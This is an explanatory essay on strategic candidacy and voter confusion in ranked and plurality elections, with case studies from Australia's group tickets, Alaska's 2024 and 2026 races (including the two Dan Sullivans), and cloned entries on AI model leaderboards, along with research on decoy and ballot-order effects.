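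Copeland's method scores each candidate by head-to-head wins minus losses. With an odd number of voters, cloning can give a losing candidate at least a tie for first place unless some rival beats both that candidate and everyone that candidate beats. If there is a Condorcet winner, who beats every other candidate one-on-one, cloning can't give anyone else a share of the victory. Finding the smallest number of clones needed is NP-hard.

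This difficulty is weak protection. It concerns the worst cases, and Elkind and colleagues point out that a proof about adding candidates can use contrived examples, which place the extra candidates on the ballots in whatever way makes the problem hard. Real lists of possible entrants are also short. Fifteen entrants give 32,768 combinations, and a laptop can try them all in seconds. A manipulator's main obstacle is not knowing how people will vote, but opinion polls or a primary election can supply much of that information.

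### Pooled transfers in Australia

Several Australian parliaments fill upper-house seats by STV, with dozens of candidates on each ballot. To spare voters from numbering them all, the law allowed each party to register a ticket, a complete ranking of the candidates. A voter could adopt a party's ticket by marking that party's box.

The tickets gave people a reason to register more small parties. Suppose seven parties with 2 per cent each rank one another above all the large parties. As each is eliminated, its votes pass to the others in the group, until the last one has 14 per cent. When a state elects six senators, the quota is about 14.3 per cent, so that party needs only a few more votes. Another party with an attractive name adds votes to the group's total, even if its voters don't know where their votes will go next.

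In the 1999 election for the upper house of New South Wales, 264 candidates stood, and Malcolm Jones of the Outdoor Recreation Party won a seat with about 0.2 per cent of first preferences. In 2013, Ricky Muir of the Australian Motoring Enthusiast Party won a Senate seat in Victoria with about 0.5 per cent. Both counts worked as designed, but many of the rankings came from deals between parties.

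New South Wales began letting voters number the parties themselves instead of adopting a ticket, and required parties to have more members and to register earlier. The federal parliament abolished Senate tickets in 2016 and told voters to number at least six parties. Victoria still used tickets for its upper house in 2022.

Abolishing the tickets is the better of the two remedies, because it keeps nobody off the ballot. Voters can still choose to pass their vote from one small party to another. However, more ballots become exhausted when voters number only a few parties.

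### Withdrawals after Alaska's primaries

In Alaska, all the candidates for an office run in one primary, and the top four advance to an instant runoff in November. If one of the four withdraws by the deadline, about two months before the election, the next finisher in the primary takes the vacant place. Everyone can therefore see from the primary results who the replacement would be.

In Alaska's 2024 US House primary, Mary Peltola won 50.9 per cent of the vote, followed by the Republicans Nick Begich (26.6 per cent), Nancy Dahlstrom (19.9) and Matt Salisbury (0.6), The Alaska Current (2024) reported. Dahlstrom and Salisbury then withdrew. They were among 11 candidates, mostly Republicans, who left their races after the primary, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Ballot for Alaska’s US House seat will include a convicted felon* (2024).

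The vacant places went to John Wayne Howe of the Alaska Independence Party, with 621 votes, and Eric Hafner, a Democrat with 467. Hafner had never lived in Alaska and was serving a 20-year sentence in a federal prison in New York for threatening public officials. The Alaska Supreme Court let him stay on the ballot, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Peltola now faced one Republican instead of three, as well as a second Democrat. She lost the seat to Begich.

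There is little evidence that the sequence was planned, although it looks that way. In the Juneau Empire's *A meeting at an Eagle River brewery helped put a convicted felon* (2024), Salisbury said he quit partly because a long talk with Begich showed how much they agreed on. He also mentioned rude treatment by Republicans who disliked his opposition to Donald Trump. Both he and Begich's adviser said Begich had not asked him to leave.

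In 2026 most of the candidates who withdrew were Democrats. Tom Begich came second in a field of 17 in Alaska's primary for governor, with 34,149 votes to fellow Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins's 36,961 (Green, 2026, *Tom Begich withdraws his campaign and endorses Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins*). He dropped out and endorsed Kreiss-Tomkins, who won with 51 per cent of first choices (Huang, 2026, *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*). Had Begich stayed in, instant runoff would have let supporters of each Democrat rank the other second. Because he withdrew, voters in November could not choose between the two candidates who had led the primary.

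In the Senate race, the Democrat David Leslie withdrew, and Gerald Heikes, a Republican who had won 1.1 per cent, took his place. Brooks (2026), in *Petersburg’s Dan J. Sullivan stays on Alaska’s U.S. Senate ballot*, explains that parties press weaker candidates to quit because many Alaskans still rank only one candidate. Peltola won the race with 50.2 per cent of first choices, so no transfers were needed.

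The House race had the longest chain of withdrawals. Matt Schultz, a Democrat, finished third with 8.1 per cent and withdrew to help Bill Hill, an independent whom the Democrats supported. Hafner, who finished fourth with 3.8 per cent, stayed on the ballot. The next three candidates all withdrew, so the last place on the ballot went to Jim McDermott, a Libertarian with 1.2 per cent. John Williams, the Democrat who finished fifth, told Brooks (2026, *In Alaska’s U.S. House race, a Libertarian and a federal inmate advance*) that if Hill lost, "it's not going to be because of me". He also complained that party officials were trying to make a choice that belonged to voters.

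### Whether Hafner cost Hill the seat

Bohrer (2026) reports in *Republican Nick Begich wins reelection to Alaska's US House seat* that Hafner won nearly 8 per cent in November and that Begich beat Hill by about 51.4 per cent to 48.7. Hill's campaign had handed out stickers calling Hafner a fake Democrat, and voters received text messages supporting Hafner from an undisclosed source. People can use such messages to promote a spoiler they did not recruit.

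On election night, when Begich was just short of half the vote, Hanson (2026) suggested in *Forget the second Dan Sullivan. Eric Hafner was Alaska's bigger spoiler* that Begich might pass 50 per cent before Hafner's second choices were counted. That would not have hurt Hill, who could not have overtaken a majority even with all of Hafner's votes. Ballots that ranked only Hafner were a more serious problem for Hill.

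Hanson (2026), in *The Alaska Race That's Closer Than the First-Choice Numbers Suggest*, later estimated how many votes were at stake by running the state's ballot file through counting software shortly before the official result. The estimate leaves out the ballots that officials count by hand.

| Candidate | First choices | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Begich | 133,602 | 137,235 |
| Hill | 116,821 | 129,237 |
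| Hafner | 21,798 | – |
| McDermott | 7,427 | – |
| Write-ins | 429 | – |
| Exhausted ballots | – | 13,605 |

Hill lost this count to Begich by 7,998 votes, while 13,605 ballots were exhausted. He would have won if about 79 per cent of those ballots had gone to him and the rest to Begich. Of the minor candidates' ballots that did transfer, 77 per cent went to Hill. Begich's official lead was slightly smaller, as a share of the vote, than in this count.

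So Hill may have lost the seat because Hafner ran, but we can't tell from the ballots. Some of the exhausted ballots came from McDermott's supporters, and some of Hafner's supporters might have skipped the race or chosen Begich if Hafner had not been running. Hafner was not a spoiler in the sense used so far, because he was eliminated before the final round. But that definition assumes that people who ranked only Hafner would have ranked nobody if he had not run. Parties that urge weak candidates to quit are betting that some of these voters would rank somebody else, which can be a reasonable bet in a race this close.

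### Leaderboards where entry is cheap

A company can enter a public leaderboard of AI models many times with less effort than it takes to run for Congress. On Arena, the best-known leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena uses all the votes to estimate a score for each model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can gain by submitting near-identical models, even if all users have the same tastes.

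Different voters judge each copy, so each copy's score contains different random errors, and the company benefits from the luckiest copy. If ten companies have equally good models, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. A company that enters five copies raises its chance to 5 in 14, or 36 per cent. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. The proofs that a ranked method is independent of clones do not apply here, because they assume that every voter ranks all the copies.

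Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance, and that no model score higher than any model its company ranked above it. If a company enters two copies, the one it ranks first keeps its own score, and the other can't beat it by luck. The second copy therefore gains the company almost nothing, and nobody has to decide which models count as copies. But if a company's best model gets an unlucky score, that also caps the scores of the models ranked below it. A company might therefore misreport its ranking to protect a weaker model that could win a separate leaderboard, such as one for models that anyone can download.

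### What entry rules cost

The two Alaskan House races show how the details of an entry rule can change who is on the ballot. The table lists who would have been on the November ballot under different rules, assuming the same primary results and withdrawals wherever the rule allowed them.

| Rule | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rule | Peltola, Begich, Howe, Hafner | Begich, Hill, Hafner, McDermott |
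| Nobody replaces a candidate who withdraws | Peltola, Begich | Begich, Hill, Hafner |
| Nobody may withdraw after the primary | Peltola, Begich, Dahlstrom, Salisbury | Begich, Hill, Schultz, Hafner |
| Candidates need 5 per cent in the primary | Peltola, Begich | Begich, Hill |

Leaving withdrawn candidates' places empty would have kept Hafner off the ballot in 2024 but not in 2026, when he earned his place. It would also make it easier for parties to reduce an election to two candidates, since they would no longer risk letting in somebody worse. A ban on late withdrawals would give voters more choice, but a candidate could still stop campaigning and endorse a rival while staying on the ballot, which might split the vote more than a formal withdrawal would. Schultz suspended his campaign a month before the 2026 primary and still came third.

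Requiring a minimum share of the primary vote is the only one of these rules that would have excluded Hafner both times. It would also have excluded every small party, and letting people vote safely for small parties is one of the main reasons for using instant runoff.

Deposits discourage people who run for fun, but they don't separate sincere candidates from harmful ones. Britain takes £500 from each parliamentary candidate and returns it to those who win more than 5 per cent of the vote. If Alaska had used a similar rule in 2026, Hafner would have got his deposit back and McDermott would have lost his. A deposit large enough to deter someone hoping to swing a seat in Congress would also deter most independents.

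A signature requirement tests whether a candidate has some real support. Juneau Empire's *How a man imprisoned in New York* reports that Hafner mailed in his application from prison, where he could hardly have collected hundreds of signatures. But a rival party's volunteers could have collected them for him, while a newcomer without an organisation has to collect them alone.

Limiting each party to one candidate prevents the party from splitting its own vote. The limit would not have removed Hafner in 2026, because he was the only Democrat left. To remove him, the party would have needed the power to decide who may use its name. With that power, the party could stop strangers from running under its name, but its officials would also gain more of the control that Williams objected to. A compromise is to let anyone run but print a party's name only beside candidates it has endorsed.

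A committee or club can usually use a simpler solution. Debian, for example, requires proposals to have sponsors, which filters out those that almost nobody supports. A stricter limit would be a mistake, because two similar drafts may both deserve a vote. It is better to allow both and count the votes with a method that is independent of clones.

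## Options that mislead or confuse voters

A counting method can work only with what voters mark. If an extra option leads some voters to mark the wrong name, or changes what they want, a better method may help little or not at all. In an unusually public case, Alaska's 2026 US Senate race, two candidates named Dan Sullivan appeared on the same ranked ballot.

### The two Dan Sullivans

Senator Dan S. Sullivan, a Republican, was seeking a third term against the Democrat Mary Peltola. On 29 May 2026 Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., a retired teacher from Petersburg, also filed as a Republican. He had joined the party two days earlier, after four decades outside it (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). He said the decision to run was his own. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In headache for Republicans, second Dan Sullivan advances in Alaska Senate race*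 (2026), he acknowledged voting for Peltola in her House races but said he was running in good faith.

Carol Beecher, the state's elections director, removed him from the primary ballot in June, concluding that he had filed "with a purpose to confuse or mislead". KFSK (2026) reported that her reasons included his late change of party, a campaign website that looked like the senator's, and his hiring of a consultant who had worked for Democrats. When her office asked how he wanted to be listed, he wrote "Dan S. Sullivan", the senator's name, and corrected it a few hours later.

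A state judge reversed the decision on 26 June. He found no "good-faith" requirement in Alaska's constitution or laws, and not enough evidence that the teacher meant to confuse anyone. Three days later the state Supreme Court ordered the teacher onto the ballot. KTOO's *Alaska Supreme Court orders a spot on the ballot* (2026) describes the hearing, in which the justices repeatedly asked why the state had not simply distinguished the two men on the ballot. A test of motives would also have given a lot of power to an elections office overseen by a Republican lieutenant governor.

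State rules call for a middle initial when candidates share a name, but the elections office argued that a single letter was not enough. Sabbatini's *Sample ballot lists ‘Sullivan, Daniel J. Jr.’ without party affiliation* gives the labels the office chose. The senator appeared as "Sullivan, Dan S. (Registered Republican) Incumbent" and the teacher as "Sullivan, Daniel J. Jr.", although he had asked for "Sullivan, Dan J." The teacher was the only one of the 16 primary candidates with no party beside his name. These labels made the two easier to tell apart but hid the fact that both were registered Republicans. The teacher came third in the primary with 2.5 per cent and advanced to November.

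### The recruitment claims and the lawsuit

On 28 October, The New York Times described an attempt to recruit the teacher and other possible spoilers. According to Hanson's summary of the report, those involved included senior aides at the Democratic Party's Senate campaign committee and people working with Peltola's campaign. One of the main sources, a campaign manager fired in August, later tried to retract her account. She said Peltola was not directly involved but was "definitely aware". Cole (2026), in *Another New York Times investigation on Peltola's campaign*, thinks readers should allow for her grudge, but points out that the newspaper also talked to a dozen people and reviewed dozens of text messages. Cole found nothing in the story suggesting that Democrats gave the teacher's campaign money. Peltola's campaign and the committee deny recruiting him or anyone else. State and federal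 criminal investigations continued after the election.

The US Justice Department had already sued on 22 October to stop Alaska from certifying the result if Peltola won by fewer votes than the second Sullivan received (Shoaib, 2026, *Trump DOJ lawyers fight sanctions bid over Alaska senate lawsuit*). A federal judge dismissed the case on 1 November because the department had not shown that a court order could remedy the harm it alleged, and the department appealed the same day.

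After Peltola won, the department told the appeals court that the case was moot and asked it to vacate the judge's ruling. The voting rights groups opposing the department want the ruling to stand and the department's lawyers sanctioned. The appeals court had not ruled on either request by 24 November (Rivas, 2026, *Voting rights groups urge court to reject DOJ bid*).

### How Alaskans voted

In *Did the “second Dan Sullivan” affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?*, Hutchinson (2026) reports voters' first choices and uses the state's anonymous record of every ballot to work out where the minor candidates' votes would have gone in a final round between Peltola and the senator.

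| Candidate | First choices | Share | To Peltola | To the senator | To neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Peltola | 144,573 | 50.10% | – | – | – |
| Dan S. Sullivan | 132,054 | 45.76% | – | – | – |
| Gerald Heikes | 6,229 | 2.16% | 18% | 41% | 41% |
| Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. | 4,829 | 1.67% | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| Write-ins | 886 | 0.31% | – | – | – |

Peltola had 575 more votes than all the other candidates combined, so the senator would have lost even if he had received all of their votes. The certified totals are slightly lower. *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026) reports 144,486 votes for Peltola, 131,965 for the senator and 4,765 for the second Sullivan.

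On the same day, Alaskans voted by 54 to 46 per cent to keep their election system, after a repeal attempt in 2024 had failed narrowly. The measure would have ended ranking, brought back party primaries and, as Percival (2026) notes in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, repealed rules meant to identify the sources of political donations. People could have opposed it for any of these reasons, so the result is little evidence of whether the ballot confused them.

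### Whom the second Sullivan's voters meant

Hutchinson's analysis for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked voting, concludes that Alaskans "knew what they were doing". That is probably right for many of the second Sullivan's voters. Of those who ranked Peltola above the senator, 73 per cent also put the Democrat first for governor, while 75 per cent of those who preferred the senator put a Republican first. Those who chose the Democrat for governor and ranked Peltola above the senator are more likely to have been protesting than to have mistaken the second Sullivan for the senator.

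The evidence is much weaker for the 43 per cent of the second Sullivan's voters (about 2,080 people) who ranked neither Peltola nor the senator. Some of them, 6 per cent of all his voters, ranked Heikes as a backup. The rest ranked no other listed candidate, so their ballots look the same whether they wanted only the second Sullivan or meant to vote for the senator and marked the wrong line.

Probably nobody mistook Heikes for the senator, yet 41 per cent of his supporters also ranked neither of the leaders. So confusion isn't needed to explain why so many of the second Sullivan's voters did the same. But the comparison is rough, because the two groups may have differed in other ways, and it doesn't rule out that several hundred voters picked the wrong Sullivan.

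The Justice Department has conceded that it can no longer establish whether people who voted for the second Sullivan meant to vote for the senator, because Alaska did not keep their ballots separate. Separating them would hardly have helped, because the public record already shows how each of these voters ranked the other candidates, and the ballots are anonymous, so nobody can ask the voters whom they meant.

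### What a transfer can repair

Before the election, FairVote argued that ranking deals with a namesake directly by letting voters choose between two people with the same name without fear of splitting the vote (Oberstaedt, 2026, *Dan Sullivan faces Dan Sullivan for Alaska Senate seat*). Whether this works for a confused voter depends on who else the voter ranks. An example is a voter who wants the senator first, Heikes second and Peltola third, but mistakes the teacher for the senator.

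| What the voter marks | Where the ballot counts in the final round |
|---|---|
| The teacher, then the senator | The senator |
| The teacher only | Nowhere |
| The teacher, then Heikes | Nowhere |
| The teacher, then Heikes, then Peltola | Peltola |

Only the first ballot ends up counting as the voter intended. It does so even if the voter never notices the mistake, or ranks both Sullivans because they aren't sure which is which. The last ballot does harm because it ends up counting for Peltola, the leading candidate the voter likes less. Under plurality, it would at least not have counted for her.

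A Condorcet method would do no better, because it would count these four ballots the same way when comparing the senator with Peltola, provided it treats a ranked candidate as preferred to an unranked one. Approval voting would let an unsure voter approve both Sullivans, but it wouldn't help a voter who approves only the wrong one.

In Alaska, about 1,640 of the second Sullivan's votes would have transferred to Peltola and 1,110 to the senator, widening her lead by about 530. The remaining 2,080 or so ballots ranked neither of them. If the final margin had been smaller than that, which is less than 1 per cent of the vote, mistakes on those ballots could in principle have decided the election, and no recount would have shown whether they did. Under plurality, all 4,829 of the second Sullivan's votes would have been in dispute.

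The second Sullivan's case also differs from Palin's in 2022. Palin changed the winner by outlasting Begich, which anyone can confirm by recounting the ballots without her. The second Sullivan had too little support to outlast any serious contender, so removing him from the completed ballots does not change the winner. Any effect he had on the outcome would have come from voters who marked their ballots differently because he was running.

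### Namesakes under plurality

When voters can mark only one name, a candidate with a misleadingly similar name or party label can change the result by confusing only a few of them. In the 1994 European Parliament elections, Richard Huggett stood in an English constituency as a "Literal Democrat" and won 10,203 votes. The Liberal Democrat lost to the Conservative by 700 votes. If the ballot had been ranked, the Liberal Democrat could have won with a net gain over the Conservative of about 7 per cent of Huggett's votes.

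A 2020 race for Florida's state senate was even closer. Newsroom America's *Peltola Campaign Linked to Effort to Recruit Second Dan Sullivan* (2026) mentions that Republican operatives paid a namesake of the Democratic candidate to run. The two men shared only a surname, Rodriguez, but the namesake received more than 6,000 votes and the Democrat lost by 32. A small number of second choices could have changed the result. These two elections make a stronger case for ranking than Alaska's, where the winner did not need second choices.

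Running a candidate who shares an opponent's name is one form of a broader tactic of promoting weak candidates. Hutchinson cites an Axios estimate that groups aligned with the two main parties spent over $16.5 million in 2026 on independent and third-party candidates in more than 40 congressional races, to draw votes from opponents. Most of these candidates don't share a name with an opponent. Their voters know whom they are choosing, and ranking protects them much better than it protects voters who confuse one candidate with another.

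Some countries try to prevent the confusion instead. After Huggett's campaign, Britain created a register of political parties and stopped candidates from using descriptions that voters could easily mistake for a registered party's. India began printing candidates' photographs on its ballots in 2015, partly because of namesakes. Photographs don't always prevent confusion, though. In St Petersburg in 2021, the opposition politician Boris Vishnevsky faced two rivals who had changed their names to Boris Vishnevsky. Their official photographs showed them with grey beards and receding hair like his.

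### Decoys that change what people want

An extra option can also change voters' preferences without causing any mistake. Suppose a club is choosing a hall for its annual dinner. Hall A costs £400 and holds 60 people, and hall B costs £700 and holds 100. Members who find it hard to weigh price against space may be split. Then hall D is added, which costs £750 and holds 90. D is larger than A, but it is both smaller and more expensive than B. Hardly anyone will choose D, but members now have an easy argument for B because it is clearly the better of the two large halls.

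Psychologists call D an asymmetrically dominated decoy. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had students choose among products such as cars, restaurants and beers, with and without such a decoy. When the decoy was included, the share of students who chose the product it was designed to help rose by about nine percentage points on average.

If voters' rankings are fixed, adding an option can only reduce the existing options' shares of first choices or leave them unchanged. If B's share rises from 46 per cent to 55 when D is added, at least nine in every hundred voters must have switched from preferring A to preferring B.

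In 1997, the political scientist Kaisa Herne tested whether the decoy effect just described also occurs with public policy. Participants chose between two hypothetical economic policies, and some also saw a third. The third was either a decoy or an extreme option, which can make the option next to it look moderate (the compromise effect). Both kinds of addition shifted choices between the original two policies. This is the most relevant evidence for committees, although the participants did not have to live under the policies they chose.

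Later attempts to reproduce the decoy effect have had mixed results. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it fairly reliably when they described options with numbers, but it usually vanished when people saw pictures or tried the options. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn made 91 attempts to produce the effect and obtained a reliable one in only 11. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that it appears only when people can easily see that one option beats the decoy and don't already have a strong preference. In 2021, Anna Trendl and colleagues ran a large experiment in which people chose between real films, and found no effect.

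If Huber and colleagues are right about when decoys work, decoys should matter little in a Senate race, because most voters already have a party and don't compare candidates on two numbers in a table. A committee comparing three quotes for the same job, or a board choosing between budgets, faces a choice much more like those in the laboratory experiments.

The counting method cannot undo the effect, because deleting D from the finished ballots does not switch anyone back to A. The Borda count would make matters worse, because members who like large halls will tend to put D just below B, where it helps B as a duplicate would.

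A committee that can measure its options has a simple defence against misleading ones. It can agree on its criteria first, then drop any option that is worse than another on all of them. No member would have a good reason to choose an option dropped this way. The rule does not suit elections between candidates, because there is no agreed list of criteria for comparing politicians.

### Name order and long ballots

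The order of names on the ballot matters most when voters know little about the candidates. California has long drawn letters at random to set the order for statewide offices and then rotated that order between districts, which makes its elections a natural experiment. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai used the results from 1978 to 2002 to estimate how much a candidate gains from being listed first.

| Contest | Gain from being listed first |
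|---|---|
| General elections, major-party candidates | None they could detect |
| Primaries, major-party candidates | One to three percentage points |
| Primaries, minor-party candidates | Up to double their usual share |
| Nonpartisan contests | About three percentage points |

Party labels seem to protect voters from the effect of ballot order, probably because they offer another way to choose. The second Sullivan had no label, but he shared a ballot with two very well-known candidates, so order is unlikely to have made much difference. Order matters more in a primary with 16 names or a club election where half the members have never met the candidates.

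The order of candidates on the ballot has more chances to affect the result under ranked voting, because voters who care only about their first choice may rank the rest from top to bottom. Australians, who must number every candidate for their lower house, call a ballot numbered straight down the page a donkey vote. Amy King and Andrew Leigh estimated that being listed first in these elections adds about one percentage point to a candidate's vote share. Tasmania prints its ballots in many different orders so that careless rankings don't all favour the same candidate.

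More options also leave voters less time for each. In experiments that Saul Cunow and colleagues published in 2021, people who faced longer lists of candidates learned less about them, relied more on irrelevant cues and more often chose somebody who did not match their own views. Clone-proof counting does not reduce this drawback of open entry. Two extra drafts of a motion may not distort the count but still take up attention that members needed for the other options.

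Ranked ballots have their own marking errors, such as giving two candidates the same rank or skipping a rank. Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley examined American ballot records and found at least one such error on about 4.8 per cent of ballots in a typical ranked contest. Most of these votes still counted, since election rules often provide a way to interpret them. But votes in ranked contests were roughly ten times as likely as votes in other contests to be rejected for an improper mark. These figures don't include voters who marked the ballot correctly but ranked the wrong candidates by mistake, because ballot records can't reveal that error.

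Incomplete rankings are far more common than marking errors and are not in themselves a problem. Huang reports that in Alaska's Senate race, 62 per cent of voters who ranked Heikes or the second Sullivan first also ranked at least one other candidate. The other 38 per cent may have disliked everyone else, expected their second choice not to matter, or not known that they could rank more. Only the last group missed a chance to rank candidates they wanted to rank, and their ballots can't be distinguished from those of the other two groups.

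### How researchers detected mistakes in Florida

Palm Beach County's "butterfly ballot" of 2000 is the best-documented case of voters voting for the wrong candidate by mistake. It listed the presidential candidates on two facing pages, with a single column of punch holes between them. Al Gore was second on the left-hand page, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan, a conservative on the right-hand page.

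Jonathan Wand and colleagues concluded that more than 2,000 people in Palm Beach County voted for Buchanan by mistake when they meant to choose Gore, who lost Florida by 537 votes. Buchanan's share was four times as high among the county's election-day voters as among its absentee voters, whose ballots had a different layout, and no other county in Florida had a significant gap of this kind. Many of his election-day voters had also chosen Democrats for other offices.

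The second kind of evidence resembles Hutchinson's use of the governor's race. Alaska has no evidence like the first kind, because the two Sullivans' labels did not vary from ballot to ballot. If the state had tried different labels in different districts, comparing the results could have shown roughly how many voters were confused, but not which ones.

It is doubtful that ranking would have made Gore the winner. A voter who misreads which mark belongs to which name can give their second choice to the wrong candidate as easily as their first. Transfers help when a voter makes one mistake, but much less when the ballot's layout causes the same mistake in every ranking.

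### Why theorems about rankings do not apply

To test whether an option is a spoiler, researchers delete it from the ballots and count them again by the same method. But voters might have ranked the remaining options differently if the deleted option had never been listed. The recount is certain to give the same winner as an election without that option only if the edited ballots match the ones voters would have cast in that election. This is an assumption about how people behave, and no counting method can make it true.

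The theorems discussed so far all start after this step. Arrow's conditions relate a group's ranking to individual rankings that are taken as given. Tideman's proof that instant runoff is independent of clones assumes that every ballot already ranks the clones next to each other. The Sullivans were not clones even by that definition, since a third of the teacher's own voters ranked Peltola between them. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows ballots to differ from preferences, but only because voters may vote strategically. It still assumes that they know their preferences and that the list of options does not change them.

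No counting method that uses only the ballots can reliably correct for voters who confuse two options. Suppose 49 voters mark only P, 47 mark only S, and four mark only N, whose name is similar to S's. In one town, the four want N and don't care about the others, so P should beat S by 49 to 47. In another town, the four meant to mark S, so S should win by 51 to 49. The ballots are identical in both towns, so any such method must treat the towns alike, and in at least one of them it will pick the wrong winner or leave the result to chance.

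Finding out which town is which takes information from outside the count, which is easiest to collect before the election. In a study of American voting machines, Paul Herrnson and colleagues had volunteers record their intended choices in a printed guide, then compared the guide with the votes they cast. An elections office could use the same method to test two versions of a ballot that has two Sullivans on it, and print the version on which fewer people pick the wrong one.
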